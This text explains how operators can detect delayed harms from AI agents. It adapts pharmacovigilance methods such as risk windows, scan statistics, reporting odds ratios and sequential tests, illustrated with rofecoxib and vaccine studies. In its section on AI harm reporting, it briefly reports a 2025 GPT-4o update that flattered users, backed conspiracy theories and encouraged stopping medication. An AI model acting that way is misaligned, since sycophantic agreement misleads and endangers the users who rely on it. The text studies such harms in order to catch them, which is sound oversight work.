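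An operator could score each conversation for risk when it ends, keep the score and date, and delete the text soon afterwards. Staff could then see that a user's scores had been rising for months, but they could not reread the conversations to find out why. They would have to ask the user, or get permission to keep later conversations, before concluding that anything was wrong.

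## How long to watch for harm after an action

A running total of risky actions can show an operator that danger is building up, but someone has to watch outcomes to find out whether harm followed. The operator has to decide how long this follow-up should last and choose a risk window, the period after the action in which an event counts as possibly caused by it. Follow-up should normally be longer than the risk window, because the days outside the window show how often the same events happen anyway.

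Drug-safety researchers face the same two choices. In trials of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), how dangerous the drug seemed depended on when researchers stopped counting events.

### How a wrong window hides harm

Suppose an agent updates the billing settings of many customers on one day. About 4 payments a day fail anyway, for reasons such as expired cards. The update causes 20 more failures, spread evenly over the first ten days. The operator can't tell from a single failed payment whether the update caused it, so they have to compare the total with the number expected.

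If failures happen independently, chance makes the count vary by about the square root of the expected number. This typical variation is the standard deviation. With b background events a day and a window of w days, the excess measured in standard deviations is

z = extra events in the window / √(b × w)

In a 10-day window the operator expects 40 failures, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so 20 extra failures are 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number. The last column shows the result if the same 20 failures come on days 20 to 29 instead.

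| Window | Failures expected | Extra failures included | Excess in standard deviations | Excess if the harm starts on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 10 days | 40 | 20 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 20 days | 80 | 20 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 40 days | 160 | 20 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Chance alone would produce the excess in the 10-day window about once in 500 tries, and the excess in the 40-day window about once in 15. The 40-day window includes every extra failure, but 30 of its days add only background failures. The 5-day window misses half of the extra failures.

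When the harm starts at once, a window half the ideal length weakens detection as much as one twice the ideal length. When the harm starts late, a window that is too short is much worse than one that is too long. With four times as many customers, the excess in the 40-day window would rise to 3.2 standard deviations, but no number of customers would let a 10-day window detect a harm that starts on day 20. An operator who is unsure when harm would start should therefore choose a longer window. If they know that it can't start before day 20, they can instead watch from day 20 to day 29, which also gives an excess of 3.2 standard deviations, without the extra customers.

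### Two drug studies that changed the window

In *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested how well a standard method, the self-controlled case series, detects the known side effects of antibiotics in US insurance records. The method compares how often patients have an event during the risk window with how often the same patients have it at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as sex or a chronic illness, can't distort the result.

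The researchers used 104 pairs of a drug and a side effect listed on its label, and 58 pairs with no known link. With a 30-day window, the method detected 73% of the listed side effects (its sensitivity) and correctly found no link in 68% of the other pairs (its specificity). Shortening the window to 15 days raised sensitivity by 5.8 percentage points and lowered specificity by 7.3.

Part of the gain may come from which pairs were included. These figures cover only pairs with enough data, of which there were 116 with the longer window and 107 with the shorter one. Among all pairs with at least one event, the shorter window barely changed sensitivity (65% instead of 66%) but still reduced specificity from 74% to 68%.

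Individual drug-outcome pairs show why no single window suits every harm. Ciprofloxacin can cause tendon rupture, and the increase in risk was larger on days 16 to 30 than in the first 15 days. For moxifloxacin and cellulitis, a skin infection that the drug is not known to cause, the estimated risk ratio was 1.07 with the 30-day window and 1.46 with the 15-day window. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to people who already have infections, so a short window mostly covers days when the original illness is still on record. An operator would have the same problem with an agent that repairs failing servers, because many servers would fail again soon after the repair due to the old fault.

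In British records of rofecoxib users, a shorter window gave a lower estimate of harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. It used a case-crossover design, comparing each person's use of the drug in a window just before the event with their use in earlier periods. The estimated increase in risk from rofecoxib was 83% with windows of three or six months, but 46% with a window of one month.

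The researchers suspect that the one-month result is too low because a prescription date is a poor guide to when someone took a painkiller. So a window should be no narrower than the precision of the records allows. An agent's log usually records the time of an action to the second, but a change may take effect only at the next restart or billing cycle, and the window should start then.

### Testing every window at once

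Vaccine trials often watch for harm over fixed periods. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* (Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues, 2024) gives typical ones: 7 days for reactions that researchers specifically ask about, 30 days for other events and 180 days for serious ones. These periods don't always match the time when risk is raised. For example, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raises the risk of fever convulsions on days 5 to 12. A 7-day window includes only three of those eight days, and a 30-day window includes all eight but adds 22 days of background risk.

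A temporal scan statistic avoids fixing the window in advance. The researcher chooses a total period of t days and a range of window lengths, and a computer scores every window that fits. In the self-controlled version that Haguinet and colleagues describe, the score is

score = a × ln((a/n) / (r/t)) + b × ln((b/n) / ((t − r)/t))

Here, a is the number of events inside the window, b is the number outside, n is their total and r is the length of the window in days. The score is zero unless the window's share of the events exceeds its share of the days. The computer keeps the highest score. It then places the same number of events at random times and repeats the search, thousands of times over. The p-value is the share of these random datasets whose highest score is at least as high as that of the real data. Because every random dataset goes through the same search, the p-value accounts for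 the number of windows searched.

In the billing example, there are 180 failures in 40 days if the counts match expectations exactly. The first ten days score 3.1, compared with 1.3 for the first five and 1.1 for the first twenty, so the scan correctly picks the ten-day window. But 3.1 is too low for an alarm. Even if the update had done nothing, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one of the 40 single days scored that high, and the scan also tests hundreds of longer windows. An operator who had good reason to choose ten days beforehand would have found the same data convincing. Scanning protects against a badly chosen window, but it needs a stronger effect or more events to raise an alarm.

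*Kawasaki disease and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccination among young children* (Baker, Baer and colleagues, 2019) used a scan to check a window chosen in advance. Kawasaki disease is a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Earlier monitoring had suggested that a new vaccine might more than double the risk in the following four weeks, although the data were also compatible with no increase. This larger study covered more than 6 million doses and found 43 confirmed cases on days 1 to 28 after vaccination, compared with 44 in a comparison period of the same length. After adjustment for age, the risk ratio was 1.07.

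To check whether the risk rose only for a few days, or after the fourth week, the researchers scanned 91 cases for clusters in every window of 1 to 28 days within the first 56 days. Testing each of these 1,190 windows separately at the 5% level would have produced up to about 60 significant results on average by chance. After correction for the number of windows, the lowest p-value was 0.34, so about a third of datasets with no effect would contain a cluster at least as strong.

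The scan couldn't find a risk that began after day 56, and 91 cases are too few to rule out a small increase. It also compares days only with each other, so it would miss an increase that was equal on all 56 days. Baker and colleagues separately compared vaccinated with unvaccinated time, which can reveal such an increase, and again found none.

Repeated exposure also makes it harder to find a comparison period. Children receive this vaccine at 2, 4 and 6 months, so for the first two doses the researchers had to fit both the risk window and the comparison period into the two months before the next dose. They would have preferred a later comparison period, in case the risk lasted longer than 28 days. Similarly, an agent that changes the same accounts every week leaves hardly any unaffected days to compare with.

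This may be why scans over time are common for vaccines and rare for drugs that people take daily. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that used one family of scan methods. Eleven of the 16 vaccine studies scanned over time, while none of the 10 drug studies did. For agents, scanning over time should work best after a single dated action, such as a bulk update. With routine weekly changes, an operator could delay each change by a month for half the accounts and compare the two halves.

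### Rofecoxib and the 14-day limit

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib between 1999 and 30 September 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it. Merck did so after a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or a placebo for three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients in the rofecoxib group had a confirmed event caused by a blood clot, such as a heart attack or a stroke, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Allowing for time under observation, the relative risk was 1.92.

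The researchers in the APPROVe trial counted events only up to 14 days after a patient's last dose. This makes sense if the harm stops soon after the patient stops taking the drug. The count is too low if the harm lasts longer, and it can be too low if the drug itself makes people stop taking it. In the rofecoxib group, 32% of patients stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. High blood pressure was the reason for 25 patients on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo. Some of these patients probably had a higher risk of a heart attack than average, but the researchers didn't count any heart attack that happened more than two weeks after the last dose.

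Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, tried to follow all participants for at least a year after the trial ended and obtained this information for 84% of them. Under the 14-day limit, the rofecoxib group had 34 heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths combined, against 18 in the comparison group. With the extra follow-up, the counts were 59 and 34, and the risk ratio fell slightly, from 2.06 to 1.79. The rofecoxib group still had more events in the first year after stopping, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the longer follow-up is compatible with lasting harm but doesn't prove it.

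### The claim that the risk began after 18 months

Bresalier and colleagues also wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. If so, people who took rofecoxib for a few weeks faced little extra risk, and nobody could have detected the problem early. The claim came from splitting the trial into two halves, which the researchers decided to do only after collecting the data.

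| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the first half, it includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial, so these 42 events can't show that the early risk was lower. The difference between the halves also comes more from the placebo group than from the rofecoxib group. The event rate on rofecoxib rose by less than a third, while the rate on placebo fell by two-thirds, with only six events in the second half.

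The *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper in 2006. According to Physician's First Watch, a news service from the same publisher, the correction concerned a misstatement about the statistical test for a change in risk over time. The journal's statistical consultant added that the data did not show that a course shorter than 18 months was safe. Merck stood by its claim. In the final analysis two years later, Baron and colleagues found that the risk ratio had not changed substantially over time, which fits a risk that starts early. A July 2026 review, *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*, still repeats the 18-month figure without mentioning the correction.

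Other studies differ on when the risk began. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* mentions observational studies that suggested a higher risk both within the first 30 days and later. Bresalier and colleagues cite a study of older patients in which the risk was higher only during the first 90 days. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clear increase only in people who had used the drug continuously for more than three months. The increase was 28% for three to six months of use and 25% for longer use. The estimated increase of 12% for one to three months of use could have been due to chance.

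Studies also disagree about the effect of dose. Some observational studies found a higher risk only above 25 mg a day, and others found one at lower doses too. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimated increases of 19% below 25 mg and 17% at 25 mg or more. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a review of 18 randomised trials in which neither dose nor trial length significantly altered the risk. Everyone in APPROVe's treatment group received 25 mg, so the trial can't show how risk changes with dose, but it is good evidence that 25 mg was not safe for long-term use.

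An operator who reads "no difference in the first 18 months" in a report on an agent should check the number of events before delaying the start of the risk window. It is safer to count from the first day by default, and to start later only if how the harm occurs rules out earlier cases.

### Two ways to count the same deaths

Merck had stronger evidence well before APPROVe ended. It was also testing rofecoxib against Alzheimer's disease in two trials, one in patients with probable or possible Alzheimer's and one in people with mild cognitive impairment. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal compared what Merck sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with an internal analysis dated 8 April 2001. They used documents from lawsuits over the drug, in which Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer.

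The table gives deaths on rofecoxib against deaths on placebo.

| Trial | Sent to the FDA, July 2001 | Internal analysis, April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 14 against 8 (until three months after the trial) | 13 against 3 (the trial year plus 14 days) |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 15 against 9 (treatment plus 14 days) | 21 against 9 (all follow-up plus 14 days) |
| Both | 29 against 17 | 34 against 12 |

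Both versions contain 46 deaths, but the internal one has a much larger gap between the groups. If the drug had no effect, the gap between two groups of equal size would have a standard deviation of about √46, or 6.8. The gap was 1.8 standard deviations in the figures sent to the FDA and 3.2 in the internal ones. Nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal, Merck's own statistician estimated that rofecoxib tripled the risk of death.

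The figures suggest that both kinds of window error occurred. In the trial on mild impairment, the count sent to the FDA stopped soon after treatment did, and the internal analysis includes six more deaths, all in the rofecoxib group. In the Alzheimer's trial, the count sent to the FDA ran longer than the internal one and included one more death on rofecoxib and five more on placebo, which made the difference look smaller. Psaty and Kronmal note that Merck's submission did not clearly explain how the company counted deaths.

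The FDA noticed the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trial anyway, and in December 2001 it questioned whether the other trial should continue. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". That trial went on for about two years after the internal analysis, and in that time another 20 people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group.

The published report of that trial lists 22 deaths after people had stopped treatment, 17 of them in the rofecoxib group. Of the 12 deaths more than 48 weeks after stopping, 11 were in the rofecoxib group. It is hard to say how many of these deaths the drug caused, because if more people in that group stopped early, they also had more time in which to die after stopping. But a count that ends 14 days after treatment stops would leave out at least those 12 later deaths, so its readers would not know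 to ask whether the drug caused them.

Psaty and Kronmal recommend collecting and analysing events both during treatment and until the end of the trial. If a harm occurs only during treatment, counting just that period can make it easier to detect, because later events would have happened anyway. If the harm lasts, the count has to cover everyone until the end of the trial, including those who stopped treatment. An operator could likewise make one count of incidents while an agent is working and a second that continues to a fixed later date and covers every account the agent has handled. The second count must include accounts where staff switched the agent off, since they may have done so because something was going wrong.

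### Enough time or enough cases

The time it takes to detect a harm can be much longer than the harm's latency. Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated their British analysis using only the data available one, two, three, four and five years after rofecoxib went on sale. In one version, they compared people who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar people who did not:

| Data available | Estimated risk, current users against past users | 95% confidence interval |
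|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.51 | 0.06 to 4.33 |
| After 2 years | 1.48 | 0.95 to 2.32 |
| After 3 years | 1.46 | 1.18 to 1.81 |

The estimate was practically the same after two years as after three, but it became statistically significant only after three, when additional cases had narrowed the confidence interval. That delay doesn't measure how long each patient had to take the drug before coming to harm. The comparison with past users may also understate the danger, because they still carry some of the extra risk if the harm lasts after people stop taking the drug.

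After two years, the case-crossover design gave a significant result, with an estimated ratio of 3.94, much higher than the 1.83 for the whole period. The researchers warn that this design overstates the risk while prescriptions are rising, as they tend to do for a new drug, so the early figure is probably too high. An agent that a company is still rolling out would cause the same problem, because it would be used more in the period before almost every incident than in the period before that.

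Combining trials could have revealed the harm sooner. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* describes a pooled analysis of 30 placebo-controlled trials by Ross and colleagues. In the 21 trials completed by December 2000, the rate of death or clot-related events was already 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo. Voluntary reports revealed the risk much later. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found that the heart-attack signal in the World Health Organization's database of such reports crossed its threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal.

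An operator with few users may therefore find nothing after a year of careful follow-up, even if the harm takes only a week to appear. The operator can use the formula from the billing example to check in advance whether a given number of actions would be enough to detect the harm. If 20 extra failures among 1,000 customers give 1.6 standard deviations, reaching 3.2 at the same rate takes about 4,000 customers.

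### Setting follow-up by what an action leaves behind

Regulators sometimes base the length of follow-up on how a treatment works, without waiting for data on how long harms take to appear. The FDA's 2020 guidance on gene therapies recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for treatments that insert DNA into a patient's chromosomes or edit the genome, because these changes are permanent and could lead to cancer years later. The guidance recommends up to five years for treatments carried by adeno-associated viruses, whose DNA mostly stays outside the chromosomes.

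Baker and colleagues also had a reason for their 28-day window. When two children in one family develop Kawasaki disease, the second falls ill within ten days of the first in more than half of cases. This suggests that whatever triggers the disease acts within days or weeks. The evidence is indirect, but it is a better basis for the window than a preference for a round number of weeks.

By analogy, an operator can start from what an action leaves behind and when that could next cause trouble. The periods below are illustrations.

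| Action | What it leaves behind | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a server | A short interruption | Hours |
| Changing billing settings | New settings, used at every payment | At least two billing cycles |
| Shortening backup retention | A setting that keeps deleting old copies | A check of the setting before the first deletion, then restore tests for a year |
| Installing a security certificate that is valid for one year | An expiry date | A check a month before it expires |
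| Granting a permission | Access, until someone revokes it | As long as the access is open, plus the time it takes to discover misuse |

Monitors can check for harm at specific times instead of continuously. A website's one-year certificate causes no trouble until it expires, when it may shut down the site. One reminder in month eleven would prevent this, and daily checks in the first month would be wasted. Other harms depend on yearly events such as an audit or a tax return. If an agent puts expenses in the wrong tax category in February, the company may not find out until it files its return the following year, so a six-month follow-up would end too soon.

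If an action creates a permanent risk, as when an AI emails personal data outside the company, there is no natural point to stop watching for harm, so the operator has to choose a limit based on cost. They might watch closely for the first few months, when misuse is perhaps most likely, and then rely on complaints, as long as the records needed to trace a complaint back to the action still exist.

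### Keeping logs long enough

When someone discovers a harm, the log of the action that caused it has to exist still. This gives a minimum retention period:

log retention ≥ longest plausible latency + detection lag + time to investigate

In the backup example, the accountant asks for a file on day 70. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, it has 20 days left to trace the loss to the agent. If the accountant asks on day 95, the log entry is gone, and the loss may look like a fault in the storage service.

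Harm can appear long after the action that caused it. The intestinal obstructions in Liu and Wu's reports took a median of 100 days to appear. If an agent's harms took as long, 90 days of logs would cover fewer than half of them, even if people discovered each harm as soon as it appeared.

Some methods of analysis need records from before the period in which an action could have caused the harm. In their case-crossover study, Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared a three-month risk window before each event with up to four earlier three-month periods, leaving a three-month gap between the window and those periods. An operator who copied this design would need at least nine months of logs before each incident, and 18 months to use all four periods. The operator would also have to keep logs of runs that led to no harm for as long, because without them nobody can tell whether the suspect action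 was unusually common before incidents.

Records of outcomes are usually in other systems, such as billing records, support tickets and access logs, and each may have its own deletion schedule. The shortest schedule limits the whole investigation. If a company keeps the agent's actions for two years but deletes support tickets after six months, it can't link a complaint to the action that caused it once the ticket is gone.

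Operators should keep checking for harm after they replace or switch off an agent. Many companies probably stop checking an agent's results when they retire it, although the settings, permissions and messages remain. Counting in APPROVe similarly stopped 14 days after the last dose. Each log entry should therefore record the agent's version, and someone should stay responsible for the remaining checks. The operator should also record how many accounts have a known outcome. Baron and colleagues lacked the extended information on heart attacks and strokes for 16% of their participants. If the customers who leave are the ones an agent has harmed, missing that share of outcomes could hide most of the harm.

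To protect privacy, an operator can delete the text of messages and documents early and keep only a short record of each action. The date, account, type of action, old and new settings, and agent version are often enough to trace a late harm. Before deleting the rest, the operator can check this by asking someone who doesn't know the cause of a past incident to find it from those fields alone.

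## Finding delayed harms in reports from many users

Even careful follow-up can miss a harm that is rare and looks like ordinary bad luck. Suppose an agent files invoices for small companies, and once in 2,000 runs it files one under the wrong supplier, so the company pays it twice some months later. A company that uses the agent 500 times a year has only a 22% chance of this happening in a given year. If it does happen, the bookkeeper will probably blame a colleague, because people also pay invoices twice. Together, 2,000 such companies would make about 500 double payments a year, enough to show a pattern if someone collected reports of them in one place.

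In other cases someone notices the error but can't tell that it is part of a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, which tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take a medicine on a schedule. A hospital that collects hundreds of doctors' corrections can find out which notes need a second look.

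### The reporting odds ratio

Reports seldom include the number of people who used the drug, so drug-safety centres often can't calculate a rate of harm. Instead, they compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular harm. If liver damage makes up a much larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs, the centre has a reason to investigate.

The same comparison works for agents. In this invented example, a shared database holds 20,000 reports, and the harm is a lost file that someone discovers weeks later:

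| | Reports of a lost file | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| This agent | A = 30 | B = 970 |
| All other agents | C = 200 | D = 18,800 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds that a report on this agent mentions a lost file by the same odds for the other agents:

ROR = (A / B) / (C / D) = (A × D) / (B × C) = 2.9

Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, give the 95% confidence interval as

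e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D))

which is 2.0 to 4.3 here. The Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, where Scholl works, treats a ratio as statistically significant if the lower limit is above 1, so the lost files would count as a signal. About 85% of the sum under the square root comes from 1/A. Collecting more reports on other agents would therefore hardly narrow the interval, while a few more reports of lost files would.

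### What the ratio leaves open

The ratio doesn't show how often the harm happens. The 30 reports could come from 10,000 users or from 10 million, and the ratio would be 2.9 either way. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against presenting such ratios as estimates of risk. It reports that comparisons of these ratios with the results of proper studies found only weak to moderate correlations, and only for certain kinds of reaction.

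Unrelated complaints can also change the ratio. Suppose a login fault brings in 2,000 extra reports on this agent. B rises from 970 to 2,970 and the ratio drops to 0.95, even though the number of people who lost files has not changed. An operator can correct for this by recalculating the ratio without the login reports. A harm that all agents cause equally often is harder to find, because the ratio stays near 1 however common the harm is. This could easily happen if most of the agents in the database use the same underlying model.

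A high ratio also doesn't prove that the agent caused the harm. Accountants may prefer this agent and may notice missing files more often than other people do. Publicity can raise the ratio too. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, studied US reports of suicidal behaviour in people taking varenicline, a drug that helps smokers quit. Of the 123 reports, 121 came in the quarter of the FDA's first warning or later. Most of the reports on two other drugs also arrived around or after the FDA's warnings. Such reports may describe real cases that people had not connected with the drug before, but a jump in their number doesn't mean the drug has become more dangerous.

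Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, note that misread ratios have caused unjustified alarm and hidden real signals among false ones. An operator who finds a high ratio should read the individual reports, then compare users of the agent with similar people who did not use it.

### Do onset times help?

Many reports include the date when a patient started a drug and the date when they fell ill. Real reactions often follow a typical delay, while coincidental illnesses can come at any time, so researchers have tried to use the delays to detect possible drug reactions.

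Scholl and colleagues tested this on 3,247 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction with a median time to onset of at least seven days. They compared each drug's onset times with those of all other drugs for the same reaction, using the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. They counted a reaction as real if it was in the drug's official product information. The table shows the share of these known reactions that each method detected:

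| Pairs included | Onset-time test | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 reports, median of 7 days or more | 16% | 60% |
| At least 15 reports, median of 7 days or more | 34% | 74% |
| At least 5 reports, median of 60 days or more | 8% | 75% |
| At least 15 reports, median of 60 days or more | 23% | 87% |

Across the twelve combinations that Scholl and colleagues tried, the onset-time test detected 8% to 34% of known reactions, while the odds ratio detected 60% to 87%. The onset-time test did worse on slower reactions, where it would have been most useful. It also added little to the odds ratio. In the group where the onset-time test did best, the odds ratio also detected 96% of the pairs that the test detected.

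Precision was similar, with 93% to 100% of each method's signals corresponding to known reactions. But the published counts imply that roughly 80% or more of all the pairs were known reactions, so even signals chosen at random would have been right about that often. The comparison may also favour the odds ratio slightly, since some reactions may have been added to the product information because of a high ratio in the past.

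Missing dates are one likely reason for the poor result. The onset time was missing for 26.5% of the reported drug-reaction pairs, though the odds ratio could still use those pairs. Recorded dates can also be unreliable. *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset* (Karimi, Star and colleagues, 2013) excluded 41% of reports of hepatitis (inflammation of the liver) and 24% of reports of angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin) because their dates were incomplete or suspiciously round, such as the first of the month.

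Late cases also tend to go unreported because nobody connects them with the drug, as may have happened with the cardiac arrests described earlier. People are more likely to report coincidental events soon after the first dose, because the timing looks suspicious.

The length of treatment matters as well, since people are less likely to suspect a drug that they have stopped taking. Karimi and colleagues compared six drugs that people normally take for up to three weeks with six that they take for three months or more. They calculated a median onset time for each drug, and the table gives the middle of those medians:

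| Reaction | Short treatments | Long treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Angioedema | 0.5 days | 8 days |
| Hepatitis | 7.5 days | 28 days |

In the reports, a slow reaction to a short treatment looks like a fast reaction to a long one. A study that followed patients with drug-induced liver injury, many of them taking the same drugs, found a median of 42 days from starting the drug to the injury. If someone takes an antibiotic for ten days, a liver problem on day 42 comes a month after the last tablet, and the doctor may not think of the antibiotic. Some early reports of hepatitis may also describe the infection the patient was already being treated for, though Karimi and colleagues doubt this explains most of them.

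Dates would be less of a problem with agents, because an operator can look up when a run took place. Short exposures would cause the same trouble. A company that tries an agent for two weeks and then cancels is unlikely to think of the agent when it finds a file missing in month five. An operator could write to former customers after six and twelve months to ask about specific problems.

### Testing again and again as reports arrive

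Reports arrive continually, and operators will usually want to analyse them along the way rather than wait a year. But each new analysis adds another chance of a false alarm. If there is no harm and an operator applies an ordinary test at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced analyses of the accumulating data, and 32% after fifty.

Sequential testing keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator looks. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe a version that works like a bet. Suppose accounting firms make up 10% of an agent's users, and the operator wants an alarm if they send more than 20% of the reports of lost files. The operator starts with a score of 1. Each report from an accounting firm multiplies the score by 1.8, and each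 report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If accounting firms send exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. A gambler who plays a fair game with one coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever owning 20 coins. In the same way, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if there is nothing to find. The operator can check it after every report and raise the alarm at 20.

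If accounting firms send 40% of the reports, the score passes 20 after about 30 reports, 12 of them from accounting firms. To test ten kinds of customer at once with the same total risk of a false alarm, the operator raises the limit to 200, which the score would pass after a little over 50 reports. Testing ten times as many groups therefore takes less than twice as many reports. The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in, which helps when the difference is small. If accounting firms sent 25% of the reports, fixed bets of this size would tend to shrink the score, and the alarm might never go off. With smaller bets, the score would tend to grow.

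Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They tested 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 to 80 reports, between 23 March and 5 April 2021, depending on how large an excess it had to detect. Two other sequential tests took between 34 and 111 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so the replay shows how quickly a test can find the affected group once someone suspects a particular harm.

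The test also requires the make-up of the whole user population, such as the 10% for accounting firms. And some groups simply report more. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members are at most b times as likely as average to report a harm, then

risk of harm in the group ≥ (β / b) × average risk

In an example from Dai and colleagues, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 40% above average. If accounting firms were twice as likely as other customers to report a lost file, sending twice their share of the reports would not be evidence that they face a higher risk.

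### Sequential tests in vaccine safety

Vaccine safety researchers already use sequential tests. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the records of several healthcare organisations, added them in 2005 under the name rapid cycle analysis, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Because the Datalink uses health records and not just voluntary reports, researchers know how many people have had the vaccine. They can compare the number of events in a risk window with the number expected from background rates. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests of this kind.

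The usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Researchers set a total allowance for false alarms, say 5%, and plan how much of it to use each time they check the data. Under the simplest plan, they can use up to a quarter of the allowance by the time a quarter of the expected data has arrived. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* cautions that these quick analyses can do little to adjust for differences between people, so a larger study should follow any signal.

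A sequential test doesn't protect against changes in the data that are unrelated to actual harm. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the Datalink's method in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer type, the opposite of what earlier studies had shown. The researchers found that recorded seizure rates had risen strongly over time, probably because data collection had improved. An operator could make the same mistake by adding a "report a problem" button at the same time as a new model, since the button would increase complaints and make the new model look worse than the old one.

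*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume that data from earlier looks stay the same. Records of agent harms will often break this assumption, for example when staff merge two reports or find that a file was never lost. The operator should save a copy of the data at every look to be able to tell whether an alarm came from new cases or from corrections to old ones.

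### Proposals for reporting harms from AI

In late April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that it flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts about people who seemed to have developed delusions through long use of ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April change can't fully explain them, and withdrawing it could not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that OpenAI responded less decisively to these cases partly because nobody had combined the individual stories into evidence of a pattern.

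They propose "aggregated individual reporting" to fill this gap. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action, such as a return to an earlier model. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, and this coverage is too broad to show how any one system behaves.

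Collecting complaints isn't enough if staff only answer them one by one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together. A company's help desk could easily handle reports about an agent the same way, restoring each lost file and closing the ticket without looking for a pattern across reports.

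Who should run the system is harder to settle. The developer knows when it updated the model and can fix the model, but may prefer to ignore bad results. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but has almost no information beyond the reports. In either case, some people may send false reports to harm a product, and many others may never report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a government reporting system modelled on those for vaccines, aviation and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report certain harms, while users could report voluntarily. Since overly broad criteria have flooded some earlier systems with unhelpful reports, the state would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and revise it as reports came in. The first list may omit delayed harms because nobody thought of them, so finding them would depend heavily on whether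 officials read the voluntary reports.

The report also mentions evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting, for example of vaccine reactions. It describes the proposed system as a complement to randomised trials and large studies.

### When the legal clocks start

California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". California's law is SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's is the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

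| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it has |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

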